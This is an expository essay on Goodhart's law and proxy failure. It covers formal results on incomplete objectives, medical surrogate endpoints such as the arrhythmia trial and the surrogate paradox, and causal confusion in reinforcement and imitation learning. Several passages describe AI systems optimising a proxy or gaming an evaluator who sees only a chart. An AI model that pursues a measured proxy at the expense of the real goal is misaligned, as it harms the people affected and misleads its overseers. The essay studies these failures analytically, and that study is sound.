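They assume that the goal varies more than the discrepancy (a > b), which guarantees that the multiplier is positive and the outcome benign. Symptom treatment can break that assumption. Suppose that, across the hospital's plans, symptom treatment varies more than disease treatment and tends to displace it, with a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5. The multiplier is then −0.25, so the plans with the best readings treat the disease less than the average plan does. This can happen even if the reading has a correlation of 0.89 with harm across untreated patients, because an optimiser chooses between plans, and across these plans the relationship is reversed.

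In Majka and El-Mhamdi's second case, a power-law discrepancy tends to be largest where the goal is smallest, and selection drives the goal to its minimum. Thinner tails make the goal fall faster, the opposite of what happens under independence. Predicting the damage therefore requires knowing how the goal and the discrepancy depend on each other, as well as the shape of the tail. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) applies the tail results to general-purpose AI, where the training objective is at best a proxy for the true one. Not knowing this dependence would limit any forecast there too. In *On the strength of goodhart's law*, Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi add causal structure, including confounding by hidden variables, and conclude that ignoring this structure during learning can lead the proxy away from the goal.

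### Features that the proxy leaves out

A proxy can also fail without any randomness. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a robot whose designers care about several features of the world but give it an objective that includes only some of them. More of any feature is better, but it uses up limited resources. If the robot settles on a best state for its objective, each omitted feature must be at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the robot could score higher by shifting some resources from that feature to one the objective includes.

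In the paper's example, the designers of a recommendation system value advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being equally, and the squares of the four amounts can't add up to more than 100. The best mix is 5 of each, for a total of 20. A system that maximises only revenue and engagement quality ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two. The sum of revenue and engagement quality rises from 10 to 14.1, but the total of all four falls from 20 to 14.1.

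Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem uses a condition called *compactness*, which they loosely describe as meaning that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. They prove that this condition holds if and only if optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes total value below any given level, provided that some feature the proxy omits can fall far enough.

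Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that compactness is both too weak and too strong a condition. In his example, people value happiness x and beauty y equally, neither can go below zero, and resources limit them to 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Maximising happiness alone leads to about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. That total is worse than starting with 3 units of each, but slightly better than starting with 2 of each. Compactness holds in both cases, so it can't explain why only the first gets worse. The condition is too strong because it excludes any measure of value with a floor, and proxies can do harm even when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

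Neth proposes a condition called *Actual Balance*, which holds when some unmentioned feature is above its minimum today and every possible state in which it is at its minimum is worse than today. If the condition holds, optimising the proxy must eventually make things worse than they are now. This follows almost at once from the result that optimisation drives unmentioned features to their minimum, so the condition already assumes most of the conclusion. But it is easier to check than compactness, because a hospital can at least ask whether its patients would be worse off than today if nobody treated any infections.

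The model fits the ward when both treatments have linear costs and share a budget, since the system then spends everything on the symptom. It fits less well when the disease causes the symptom. In the version with rising costs, the cheapest way to lower the reading by 1.25 includes 0.25 units of disease treatment and costs 0.625, while using only the symptom treatment would cost 0.78. Curing some of the disease therefore saves money, which violates the assumption that more of any feature always uses up resources. The theorem would wrongly predict no disease treatment.

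Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that designers can avoid the loss by updating the proxy as the world changes. Neth objects that designers would have to measure how much each feature matters in each state, and people use proxies because they can't do that. He prefers to stop optimising once things get worse. He notes that Gao and colleagues saw a similar rise and fall in true value when they trained systems against a simplified reward model. But somebody has to notice that true value is falling in order to stop in time, and on the ward a drop in temperature would hide that.

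### From whom the cause is hidden

Suppose the hospital buys a blood test that detects the infection and gives the results to the system. Whether patients benefit depends on who lacked that information before.

The system itself may have lacked information about the infection. Suppose its score counts survival, but it learned from records that show only that patients with normal temperatures survive more often. It therefore gives paracetamol to move patients into this apparently safer group. Records that include the blood test can correct this mistake if some infected patients received paracetamol and others received antibiotics. They would show that antibiotics help infected patients survive and that paracetamol makes no difference. Because the score counts survival, the system would then score higher by switching to antibiotics.

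If the score counts only the temperature reading, the objective omits the infection causing the fever. The system may represent the infection very accurately and use the blood test to predict how long a dose of paracetamol will keep the fever down. But more data does not help the patient until the designers include the infection, or survival, in the score. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem covers this case, and it holds however much information the system has.

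The evaluator may also be unable to see the cause. Suppose a doctor scores each case on whether the infection has cleared, which is what the designers want, but can see only the temperature chart. If the chart looks normal, the doctor will give a high score even if the system has a blood test showing that the infection remains. Extra data might make this worse by helping the system predict which charts the doctor will score highly. The doctor needs the result of a blood test that the system can't influence.

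Mateusz argues that all Goodhart problems come from misunderstanding the causal relationships between actions, target and measurements. That describes the system that confused low temperature with safety, but not the doctor, who may fully understand how infection, fever and paracetamol are related and still not know whether this patient has an infection. If neither has the blood test, giving it only to the system leaves the doctor's scores just as easy to raise with paracetamol.

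## Surrogate endpoints in medicine

A trial that measures deaths may need thousands of patients and many years, so medical researchers often rely on a proxy that changes sooner, such as blood pressure or tumour size. A measure that replaces the outcome that matters to patients is called a *surrogate endpoint*. Fleming and Powers (2012), in *Biomarkers and surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, sort endpoints into four levels. The top level contains direct measures of how patients feel, function or survive, and the bottom level contains measures that only correlate with these, such as raised body temperature in bacterial pneumonia.

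### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

After a heart attack, many survivors have ventricular premature beats, extra heartbeats that start too early in one of the heart's lower chambers. These often cause few or no symptoms. According to Maloney's editorial *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1989), earlier studies had found that patients with more frequent or severe premature beats were more likely to die, regardless of how well their hearts pumped. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed these beats, and many doctors reasoned that this would also prevent the rhythm disturbances that cause sudden death.

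Nobody had shown that the drugs saved lives. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved them for life-threatening rhythms and for milder ones that caused symptoms, but doctors also gave them to many other patients. Maloney reports the manufacturers' estimate that more than 200,000 Americans were taking them in April 1989. A pilot study of about 500 patients had tested whether a large trial was feasible, but it could not show whether the drugs reduced deaths.

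The large trial began in June 1987 at 27 centres, according to Veeva's copy of its registry record. It enrolled people who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six premature beats an hour. Doctors first tried encainide, flecainide or moricizine on each patient and checked with a portable heart monitor whether the premature beats subsided. Only patients whose premature beats subsided entered the main trial, where they were randomly assigned a drug that had worked for them or a placebo. This was a favourable test for the drugs, because everyone who received one had already shown the desired change in the proxy.

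By 30 March 1989, 1,727 of the 2,309 recruits had entered the main trial. The investigators' *Preliminary report* (1989) gives the results for encainide and flecainide after an average of ten months:

| | Drug (730 patients) | Placebo (725 patients) | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) | 2.5 (1.6 to 4.5) |
| Deaths from arrhythmia and non-fatal cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) | 3.6 (1.7 to 8.5) |

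That is about one extra death for every 22 patients treated. The investigators stopped giving both drugs in April 1989. Journal Watch reports a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. The trial continued with moricizine in patients at higher risk, but this part also ended early, in August 1991. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) reports that it ended because too many patients died of heart problems in their first two weeks on moricizine and a long-term benefit had become unlikely.

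The count of premature beats may have misled doctors in two ways. Premature beats may be largely a symptom of a damaged heart, which can also produce fatal rhythms, and suppressing the beats does not repair the damage. The drugs can also cause dangerous rhythms. Fleming and Powers think the deaths probably came from effects of the drugs that the count did not capture. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* attributes the deaths to scarring and to areas of heart muscle that still had a poor blood supply. Both explanations could be true, because a drug may be more dangerous in a scarred heart, but the exact mechanism remains uncertain.

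The trial compared drugs with placebo, so it can't show what suppressing the beats would do on its own. Suppression may have prevented some deaths while the drugs' other effects caused more. Two other findings suggest that suppression does little to prevent deaths. Maloney notes that beta blockers, another class of heart drug, improved survival after a heart attack, apparently for reasons unrelated to premature beats. In a later trial in patients with heart failure, the drug amiodarone suppressed premature beats but did not significantly reduce sudden deaths.

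Doctors could not easily have discovered the harm by watching their own patients. In the trial, patients whose beats were easy to suppress died of arrhythmia less often than those whose beats were hard to suppress. A doctor who compared the two groups could have concluded that suppression saves lives, although easy suppression was partly a sign of lower risk.

The trial's investigators said they did not know whether the results applied to other kinds of patients. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have since extended the warning against flecainide to heart conditions that the trial did not study. Even if some of those patients can take the drug safely, suppressing premature beats was a poor guide to survival in the trial's own patients.

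### Prentice's criteria

Also in 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a formal definition of a surrogate. As *Informed decision‐making* explains, he wanted a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate to be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome as well. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* sets out his conditions as four criteria:

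1. The treatment affects the true outcome.
2. The treatment affects the surrogate.
3. The true outcome depends on the surrogate.
4. Among patients with the same surrogate value, the true outcome does not depend on the treatment.

The fourth criterion is the most demanding, because it fails if the treatment also affects patients in a way that the surrogate does not capture. Fleming and Powers give the example of a trial that compared standard and high doses of the anaemia drug Epogen in 1,233 patients with end-stage kidney disease. The surrogate was haematocrit, the share of blood volume made up of red cells. The third criterion held, since patients' risk of death was about 30% lower for every ten points of haematocrit. The high dose raised haematocrit, but it also raised the rate of death or heart attack by 30%, at least partly by making blood clots more likely, so the fourth criterion failed.

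Even if a surrogate meets all four, a treatment that improves it can harm patients. Suppose that a patient's risk of death depends only on whether a reading is low, normal or high, and that the risks are 10%, 5% and 20%. Without treatment, 10% of patients have a low reading, 50% a normal one and 40% a high one. The treatment changes these shares to 30%, 30% and 40%. It has lowered the average reading, and lower readings generally go with lower risk. Deaths nevertheless rise:

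Untreated: 0.1 × 10% + 0.5 × 5% + 0.4 × 20% = 11.5%

Treated: 0.3 × 10% + 0.3 × 5% + 0.4 × 20% = 12.5%

The treatment moved some patients' readings from normal to low and did not help patients with high readings. All four criteria hold because the reading accounts for the treatment's whole effect. The criteria don't require every fall in the reading to be good for the patient.

To check the criteria, researchers need to know how the treatment affects the true outcome, and once they know that, they no longer need a surrogate for that treatment. They want one for the next treatment, but a surrogate that meets the criteria for one treatment can fail them for another. A remaining effect may also exist even if a trial doesn't detect it. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a set of reporting guidelines, calls the criteria conceptually important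 but of limited use in practice.

### The surrogate paradox

In *Criteria for surrogate end points*, Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) coined the term *surrogate paradox* for cases in which a treatment improves the surrogate, and improving the surrogate benefits the true outcome, yet the treatment makes the true outcome worse. They showed that this can happen even with surrogates that meet several formal definitions in use at the time.

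A simple linear example shows how. Let Z be 1 for treated patients and 0 for untreated ones, S the surrogate, U its value without treatment, and H the harm:

S = U − 0.5Z

H = 0.4S + 0.3Z

The treatment lowers the surrogate S by 0.5, and each unit of S adds 0.4 to the harm, so lowering S reduces harm by 0.2. But the treatment also has a side effect that directly adds 0.3 to the harm. The net effect is −0.2 + 0.3 = +0.1, so patients do worse even though the surrogate improves. A second drug with the same side effect that lowered S by 1 would reduce harm by 0.1 overall. Whether S is a valid surrogate therefore depends partly on the drug.

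In 2013 the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele described three ways the surrogate paradox can arise. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) summarises them and defines the paradox slightly more broadly than Chen and colleagues do. Its definition requires the surrogate and the outcome to be associated, but does not require one to affect the other.

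The harm in the linear example, and probably in the arrhythmia trial, comes through a *direct harmful path*. Fleming and Powers describe another case, the drug torcetrapib. Added to a statin, it raised "good" HDL cholesterol and lowered "bad" LDL cholesterol further. The investigators stopped the trial early because more patients were dying on the combination, possibly because torcetrapib also raised blood pressure. Cholesterol's success as a surrogate for statins did not make it a good surrogate for a drug that worked differently.

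*Confounding* can make a surrogate look harmful when it is harmless or even protective. To adapt the linear example, suppose that U is now the severity of an infection and S is a fever that helps to fight it:

S = U − 0.5Z

H = 0.6U − 0.2S

In untreated patients S equals U, so each extra unit of fever goes with 0.4 more harm, as before. But the fever itself reduces harm, so a treatment that lowers it by 0.5 increases harm by 0.1. Records of untreated patients would be the same in both examples.

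If the surrogate has no effect of its own on the outcome, confounding makes the treatment useless rather than harmful. Fleming and Powers give the example of pregnant women with HIV. Those with fewer CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, are more likely to pass the virus to their babies, because a high level of virus in the blood both lowers the CD4 count and makes transmission more likely. Raising the count late in pregnancy with interleukin-2, which stimulates immune cells, would not protect the baby, but a drug that greatly reduced the level of virus for long enough probably would.

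Finally, a treatment can lower a surrogate on average yet increase harm if it lowers the surrogate mainly in patients whose harm doesn't depend on it. Suppose there are two equally large groups of patients. In the first, the treatment lowers the surrogate by 2, but the surrogate has no effect on harm. In the second, the treatment raises the surrogate by 0.5, and each unit adds 0.8 to harm. On average, the treatment lowers the surrogate by 0.75, and each unit of the surrogate adds 0.4 to harm. Multiplying these averages gives a predicted fall in harm of 0.3. But harm actually rises by 0.4 in the second group and by 0.2 overall, even though the treatment affects harm only through the surrogate.

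*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions, based on work by Parast and colleagues, that together rule out the paradox. For a surrogate where lower is better, these are roughly that harm never decreases as the surrogate rises, that treatment shifts the whole distribution of the surrogate downwards or leaves it unchanged, and that treated patients do no worse than untreated patients with the same surrogate value. The example with low, normal and high readings violates the first condition, since a low reading is more dangerous than a normal one. The linear example violates the third condition.

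Researchers can check such conditions in a study that records both surrogate and outcome. But *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (2025) considers what happens when a later study records only the surrogate. Conditions that held in the earlier study may not hold in the later one, and researchers can't tell from the later data whether a direct harmful path has appeared.

The same problem affects decisions about whom to treat. *Evaluating Surrogates in Individualized Treatment Rules* (2025) gives an example in which the surrogate and the outcome are strongly related, but treatment worsens the surrogate and improves the outcome for everyone. A rule that maximises the surrogate would treat nobody, although everybody would benefit. Even if treatment improves both measures in every patient, such a rule can do worse than choosing patients at random when there is only enough money to treat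 some of them. This can happen if the patients whose surrogate improves most are those whose outcome improves least.

### Correlation across patients and across trials

Doctors often defend a surrogate by pointing out that patients who do well on it live longer. Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, call this *patient-level* surrogacy and contrast it with *trial-level* surrogacy, where treatments with a larger effect on the surrogate also have a larger effect on the final outcome. Any group of patients can provide evidence of patient-level surrogacy, but evidence of trial-level surrogacy requires several randomised trials that measured both the surrogate and the outcome. Each trial provides one point on a graph of the treatment's effect on the outcome against its effect on the surrogate. R² is the share of the variation in outcome effects that the surrogate effects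 account for.

A measure that predicts how individual patients fare may not predict how much a treatment helps them. Some patients with breast cancer receive drugs before surgery, and they have a *pathological complete response* if the tissue samples taken at surgery contain no remaining invasive cancer. In a meta-analysis of 12 trials with 11,955 patients, Cortazar and colleagues found that patients with a complete response had less than half the rate of relapse, other such events or death of those without one (a hazard ratio of 0.44). But across the trials, the amount by which a treatment raised the response rate barely predicted how much it improved this outcome (R² = 0.03).

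Confounding or direct effects of the drugs could explain this. Patients with less dangerous tumours, for example, may both respond better and live longer. Buyse and colleagues think the most important explanation may be that doctors act on the surrogate. If patients without a complete response receive stronger treatment after surgery, that treatment may make up for a weaker drug given before surgery. The surrogate could then be a real cause of survival and still fail to predict which drug is better.

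Critics of the meta-analysis objected that 12 trials were too few, that their treatments differed greatly and that the analysis did not select patients by tumour subtype. These objections justify caution about the figure of 0.03, but the patient-level result still isn't evidence about treatment effects. The FDA accepts a complete response as grounds for provisional approval and asks for evidence of long-term benefit before full approval. Comparisons between responders and non-responders remain common, and *Pathological complete response and major pathological response as surrogate endpoints*, a review on liver cancer, offers them as support for using response as a surrogate.

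Pooling trials helps researchers find out whether the patients whose surrogate improved are also the ones who benefited, which is hard to do with a single trial. As Wolfson and Henn (2014) explain in *Hard, harder, hardest*, each patient receives either the treatment or the control, so nobody can observe the same patient's surrogate under both. Answering the question therefore requires strong assumptions, many of which a single trial can't test.

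The paradox can still occur when the trial-level correlation is high. Suppose that every drug in a class has the direct effect of 0.3 from the linear example, but the drugs lower the surrogate by different amounts. The change in harm is 0.3 − 0.4 × (fall in surrogate). The correlation across trials is perfect, yet every drug that lowers the surrogate by less than 0.75 harms patients. Shafie Khorassani and colleagues make the same point about small treatment effects and describe a way to estimate how much the surrogate must improve before harm becomes sufficiently unlikely.

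### What a good surrogate saves

Doctors still use surrogates despite these failures, and a good one can shorten a trial by years. Buyse and colleagues analysed eight trials with 21,480 patients who had early HER2-positive breast cancer, a type with high levels of a protein that drives growth. They compared overall survival with disease-free survival, the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies. The patient-level correlation was 0.90 and the trial-level R² was 0.85. It took about 72 months for a fifth of patients to relapse or die, and about 156 months for a fifth to die. A trial that uses disease-free survival can therefore finish in about half the time, and patients can get a better treatment years earlier.

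Blood pressure has even broader support as a surrogate. Fleming and Powers describe evidence from randomised trials of about 500,000 patients, which an FDA advisory committee considered in 2005. Researchers examined several classes of drug separately because each might have its own side effects. Reductions in blood pressure predicted reductions in strokes very well, in heart attacks and deaths less well, and in heart failure poorly. Even a well-validated surrogate may therefore be reliable for only some outcomes.

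A surrogate can also make a useful treatment look useless. In a trial of interferon-gamma for chronic granulomatous disease, an inherited immune disorder, the drug reduced serious infections by 70%. It had no detectable effect on how well patients' cells killed bacteria, a measure the investigators had seriously considered using as the main endpoint. If they had chosen it, they would probably have rejected an effective drug.

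Because trials with surrogate endpoints are smaller and shorter, they are also less likely to detect rare or delayed side effects, which the surrogate is most likely to miss. This may matter less in other fields. In industry experiments, some analysts predict long-run effects from a "surrogate index" of short-run measures. According to *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), most participants in a workshop on these experiments did not think that effects often changed sign over time.

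### How often surrogates predict survival

Cancer research offers the most systematic recent evidence, and much of it is discouraging. *Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment* cites a review of cancer drugs approved on surrogate endpoints, in which only 14% showed an improvement in overall survival after approval. Some of the other 86% may still extend life, since later trials can be too small or too short to show a gain, and some may improve quality of life instead. The paper also cites an analysis in which using surrogates saved relatively little time, which suggests that the large saving in early breast cancer is not typical.

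Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care has thresholds for judging surrogates. It considers one highly reliable if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the trial-level R² is at least 0.72, and invalid if the upper end is no more than 0.49. Anything else is uncertain. The table applies these thresholds to figures from Buyse and colleagues and from DeMets, Psaty and Fleming (2020), *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?*

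| Setting | Surrogate and final outcome | Trials | R² (95% confidence interval) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, drugs before surgery | Complete response; event-free survival | 12 | 0.03 (0.00–0.25) | Invalid |
| Early HER2-positive breast cancer | Disease-free survival; overall survival | 8 | 0.85 (0.67–1.00) | Uncertain |
| Advanced colorectal cancer, earlier analysis | Progression-free survival; overall survival | 10 | 0.98 (0.88–1.00) | Highly reliable |
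| Advanced colorectal cancer, later analysis | Progression-free survival; overall survival | 22 | 0.46 (0.24–0.68) | Uncertain |
| Checkpoint inhibitors | Response rate; overall survival | 24 | 0.32 (0.05–0.79) | Uncertain |
| Checkpoint inhibitors | Progression-free survival; overall survival | 24 | 0.18 (0.00–0.66) | Uncertain |

Even disease-free survival in HER2-positive breast cancer, which Buyse and colleagues consider a success, narrowly misses the top grade. A surrogate can also lose its value. In colorectal cancer, progression-free survival, the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies, predicted overall survival almost perfectly when few drugs were available for patients whose cancer had progressed. Buyse and colleagues suggest that it became a weaker predictor as better treatments for those patients appeared.

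Trial-level correlation also has critics. Reviews of cancer screening have reached different conclusions about whether the number of advanced cancers can stand in for deaths. In *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint*, Sasieni, Brentnall and Duffy (2026) used simulations to examine whether pooling trials is a suitable way to settle the question, and proposed an alternative.

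Checkpoint inhibitors are cancer drugs that help the immune system attack tumours. The figures in the table come from an analysis by Ritchie and colleagues, who found that effects on survival had a correlation of 0.57 with effects on response rate and 0.42 with effects on progression-free survival. The intervals are wide, so the true relationship could be anywhere from almost none to fairly strong. *Heterogeneity of progression-free survival surrogacy by sex in randomized trials testing immunotherapy* explains why these drugs might differ from chemotherapy. Their benefits can be delayed and long-lasting, and a tumour sometimes appears to grow before it shrinks, so an early scan may make a drug look worse than it is.

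DeMets and colleagues suggest measuring how long each patient's tumour stays in response and counting patients who never respond as zero. If a drug doubles both the number of responders and the length of their responses, this measure rises fourfold, while the response rate only doubles. It should detect lasting benefits better but, like the older measures, would reveal little about harm the drug causes elsewhere in the body.

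## When the learner does not observe the cause

A system rewarded for the right outcome may still act on a symptom if the cause is missing from its inputs, like the hospital system that gave paracetamol because its records lacked the blood test. In reinforcement learning, the system tries its actions and receives the true reward. This should correct the mistake, though that depends partly on how the system uses its experience.

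### The dog and the barometer

Ashton (2020), in *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning*, describes a simulated dog in Scotland that wants to dress correctly for its walk. Air pressure is either high or low, and the dog can't observe it. Pressure drives both the reading on a barometer in the house and the weather in the next period, and each matches the pressure 90% of the time. The barometer also has a button that makes the next reading high whatever the pressure is:

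button → reading ← pressure → weather

In each period the dog can wait, press the button, go out in its coat or go out without it. Going out ends the episode. The dog earns 8 points for going out without the coat in sunshine and 4 for going out with it in rain, and loses 8 if it is dressed wrongly for the weather. It loses 1 point each time it waits or presses the button. The reward therefore measures the target correctly, and the barometer reading is only a clue to the weather.

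In the first experiment, high and low pressure are equally likely in every period, whatever the pressure was before. After a natural high reading, the chance of sunshine is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, so going out without the coat earns the dog an average of 0.82 × 8 − 0.18 × 8 = 5.12 points. After a low reading, going out in the coat earns an average of only 1.84. After a forced high reading, the chance of sunshine is 50%, so going out without the coat earns nothing on average. These figures ignore a small discount on later rewards.

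The best strategy is to wait for a natural high reading. This takes one wait on average and earns 5.12 − 1 = 4.12. A dog that presses the button whenever the reading is low earns 5.12 half the time and −1 the other half, for an average of 2.06.

Ashton tested two standard algorithms. A deep Q-network (DQN) trains a neural network to estimate the total reward that will follow each action in each situation. It keeps a memory of past experience and trains on random samples from it. DQN is *off-policy*, meaning that it can learn about one strategy from experience gathered while following another. Advantage actor-critic (A2C) is *on-policy*, so it learns only from the results of the strategy it is currently following. Ashton trained each algorithm ten times with pressure visible and ten times with it hidden:

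| Algorithm | Pressure | Mean reward | Strategy learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | Visible | 5.39 | Waits for high pressure (10 of 10 runs) |
| DQN | Hidden | 2.05 | Presses the button when the reading is low (10 of 10) |
| A2C | Visible | 4.80 | Waits for high pressure (7 of 10) or goes out at once and dresses according to the barometer (3 of 10) |
| A2C | Hidden | 4.15 | Waits for a high reading (10 of 10) |

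DQN did better than A2C when it could observe the pressure, so it is not simply the weaker algorithm. Ashton hypothesises that its difficulty when the pressure is hidden comes from its memory. The memory does not store the dog's previous action with each reading, so DQN cannot distinguish natural high readings from forced ones, and it mixes the good results that follow one kind with the poor results that follow the other.

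Suppose that a quarter of the high readings in the memory are forced. Going out without the coat after a high reading then appears to be worth 0.75 × 5.12 = 3.84, so pressing the button appears to be worth 3.84 − 1 = 2.84. That is more than the 1.84 for going out in the coat, although pressing and then going out without it is really worth −1. Pressing also looks better than waiting, because both lose a point and only pressing guarantees a high reading. The dog gets wet about half the time after it presses, but DQN values a press by the reading that follows it, so the lost points lower its estimate for all high readings rather than for pressing the button in particular.

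Ashton suggests that A2C avoids this because the dog's current strategy carries some information about its past actions. If the dog's current strategy is never to press the button, every high reading in the data is natural. Another possible reason is that A2C usually evaluates an action partly by the rewards that arrive several steps later, so a soaking counts directly against the press that led to it. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

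Adding earlier readings and actions to the dog's inputs may solve the problem, according to Ashton. Pressure would still be hidden, but a dog that knows it has just pressed the button can ignore the reading. In real applications, though, the effects of a hidden cause may last longer than any history the system keeps.

In a second experiment, pressure has a 75% chance of staying the same from one period to the next. The current weather now gives the dog a further clue, and waiting is less useful because low pressure tends to last. With pressure hidden, A2C found the best strategy in all ten runs. In this strategy, the dog dresses according to the barometer and goes out, but waits if the reading is low while the weather is fine. A2C's mean reward was 3.58, and DQN's was 0.87. In eight runs DQN pressed the button whenever the reading was low, and in the other two it pressed unless the reading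 was high and the sun was out. Pressing reduces the reward more here because a dog that forces a high reading and goes out without its coat meets rain about 66% of the time.

The experiment used one small world and two algorithms on their default settings, and Ashton asks whether A2C's success is an artefact of that setup. The experiment still shows that a correct reward and plenty of practice are not always enough.

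### Brake lights and copied actions

In imitation learning, a system learns from recordings of an expert and doesn't try any actions during training. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. One model learns from images of the road and the dashboard, and another from the same images with the dashboard covered. Both predict the driver's actions well on the recordings. On the road, the model trained with the dashboard visible drives badly because it has learned to brake when the light is on, and the light stays off until it brakes.

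This problem differs slightly from the dog's because the pedestrian the driver braked for is in plain view. The cause is among the model's inputs but isn't labelled as the cause. The light is on because the driver was braking a moment ago, and a driver who was braking then is usually still braking now. The previous moment is a confounder, since it affects both the light and what the driver does next.

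De Haan and colleagues reproduced the problem in two simple control tasks and three Atari video games by adding the expert's previous action to the model's inputs. In the games, the action appeared as a small number on the screen. Models given this extra input needed far more demonstrations to perform as well as models without it, or never performed as well. In Pong, a tennis game, the model that saw the number predicted the expert's actions in new recordings more accurately but scored fewer points when it played.

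They also cite a driving experiment by Dequan Wang and colleagues in the game *Grand Theft Auto V*. A model that could see the car's recent path predicted the expert better than one that couldn't, but the model with the extra information drove only about half as far and needed more than twice as many interventions. Anyone choosing between models by testing them on recordings would have picked the wrong one both times.

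As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues propose letting the system act. They trained one network to work with any subset of its inputs, tried different subsets in the environment, and used the total reward from each run to decide which inputs to keep. In the two control tasks, this found the true causes after tens of episodes. Asking the expert what to do in selected situations also helped in the control tasks but failed in the Atari games. They think it failed because agreement with the expert is an imperfect proxy for reward.

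Later work concentrated on the most common form of the problem, in which the system repeats its last action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) offers a remedy that does not require the system to practise in the environment, because the designers already know which input is misleading. *GABRIL* (2025) still describes causal confusion as common, and uses records of where people looked to guide a model towards the inputs that matter.

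### Treatment missing from the records

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one program learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the pattern in the data was real because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care. This worked so well that they died at a lower rate than pneumonia patients in general.

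*Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that the doctors thought that explanation was probably right, and that people with asthma probably also notice breathing trouble earlier and seek help sooner.

One of the project's datasets, which Caruana and colleagues analysed again, describes 14,199 patients with 46 facts about each, such as age, blood tests and X-ray findings. Treatment is not among them. The missing variable here is a step between asthma and survival, not a common cause of the two:

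asthma → intensive care → survival

asthma → survival

The first path improves survival and the second reduces it, and in the records the first is stronger. A model trained on these records can correctly estimate P(death | asthma) for patients who receive the usual care. But a hospital deciding whom to admit needs P(death | asthma, do(treat at home)), and treating patients at home removes the first path. If the hospital relied on the model's estimate, it would send asthma patients home without the care that made the estimate accurate.

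No patient was harmed, because the researchers never used the neural networks, which were the most accurate models. They assumed that the networks had also learned the asthma rule, but they worried more about similar rules they had not found. They chose logistic regression instead, a simpler method that gives each fact a visible weight. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the researchers could change that weight. Setting it to zero would treat asthma patients as average, which still understates their risk at home. A better value has to come from medical knowledge, since the records don't contain it.

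Newer analyses show the same pattern. In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) reanalysed pneumonia records from 1989. Whichever type of model they used, patients with a history of asthma had 20% lower odds of death, and those with a history of chest pain had more than 30% lower odds. In three decades of intensive care records from one hospital, they also found that patients with a dangerously high blood sodium level, above 155 mEq/L, were less likely to die than patients at 145, the top of the healthy range. Treatment with water and electrolytes became more common at about the level where the risk began to fall.

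Better medicine can make such an indicator more misleading. Lengerich and colleagues found that patients with very high creatinine, a sign of kidney failure, had a lower risk than patients with moderate levels, and that the gap widened as treatment improved. They warn that a system trained on such data might give patients with very high creatinine lower priority, or even treat a high level as a goal.

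### Learning from somebody who can see more

A similar problem occurs when the records come from an expert with better information than the learner. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) gives the example of robots that collect training data with good sensors in a controlled setting, while the robot that later learns from the data has cheaper ones. The expert's choices then depend on something the learner can't see, and an action can look good only because the expert chose it at the right moments.

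Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with Pong. An expert program played with the whole screen visible, and the learner saw recordings in which the opponent and the score were masked. The expert tended to hit the ball to the centre only when the opponent was stuck in a corner, so shots to the centre looked better in the masked recordings than they were. Two versions of DQN, one with a memory for earlier frames, trained on these recordings, and neither learned to play effectively. A third trained by playing the masked game and also failed. Practice did not make up for the missing information in this case, although covering half the screen also made the game harder.

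The alternative that Li and colleagues propose assumes the worst about whatever the recordings can't show. For a single decision, the guaranteed value of an action x in situation s is:

P(x | s) × (average reward when the expert chose x) + (1 − P(x | s)) × (lowest possible reward)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the expert plays to the centre 20% of the time and wins 90% of those points. An ordinary learner would expect to win 90% of points by always playing to the centre. But the recordings don't show what a shot to the centre would have done in the other 80% of cases, so the true figure could be anything from 18% to 98%, and only the 18% (0.2 × 90%) is guaranteed. For a whole game, the method also assumes the worst next situation whenever the expert chose a different action. Li and colleagues report that the method beat standard DQN in all twelve of the altered Atari games.

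An ordinary learner does worse when the hidden variable influenced the expert more strongly. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) varied this influence in simulated one-step decisions. The standard policy earned less reward as the influence grew, while a policy that also used a recorded signal of the hidden variable continued to do well. Such a signal can sometimes replace the hidden variable itself, but the data must meet further conditions.

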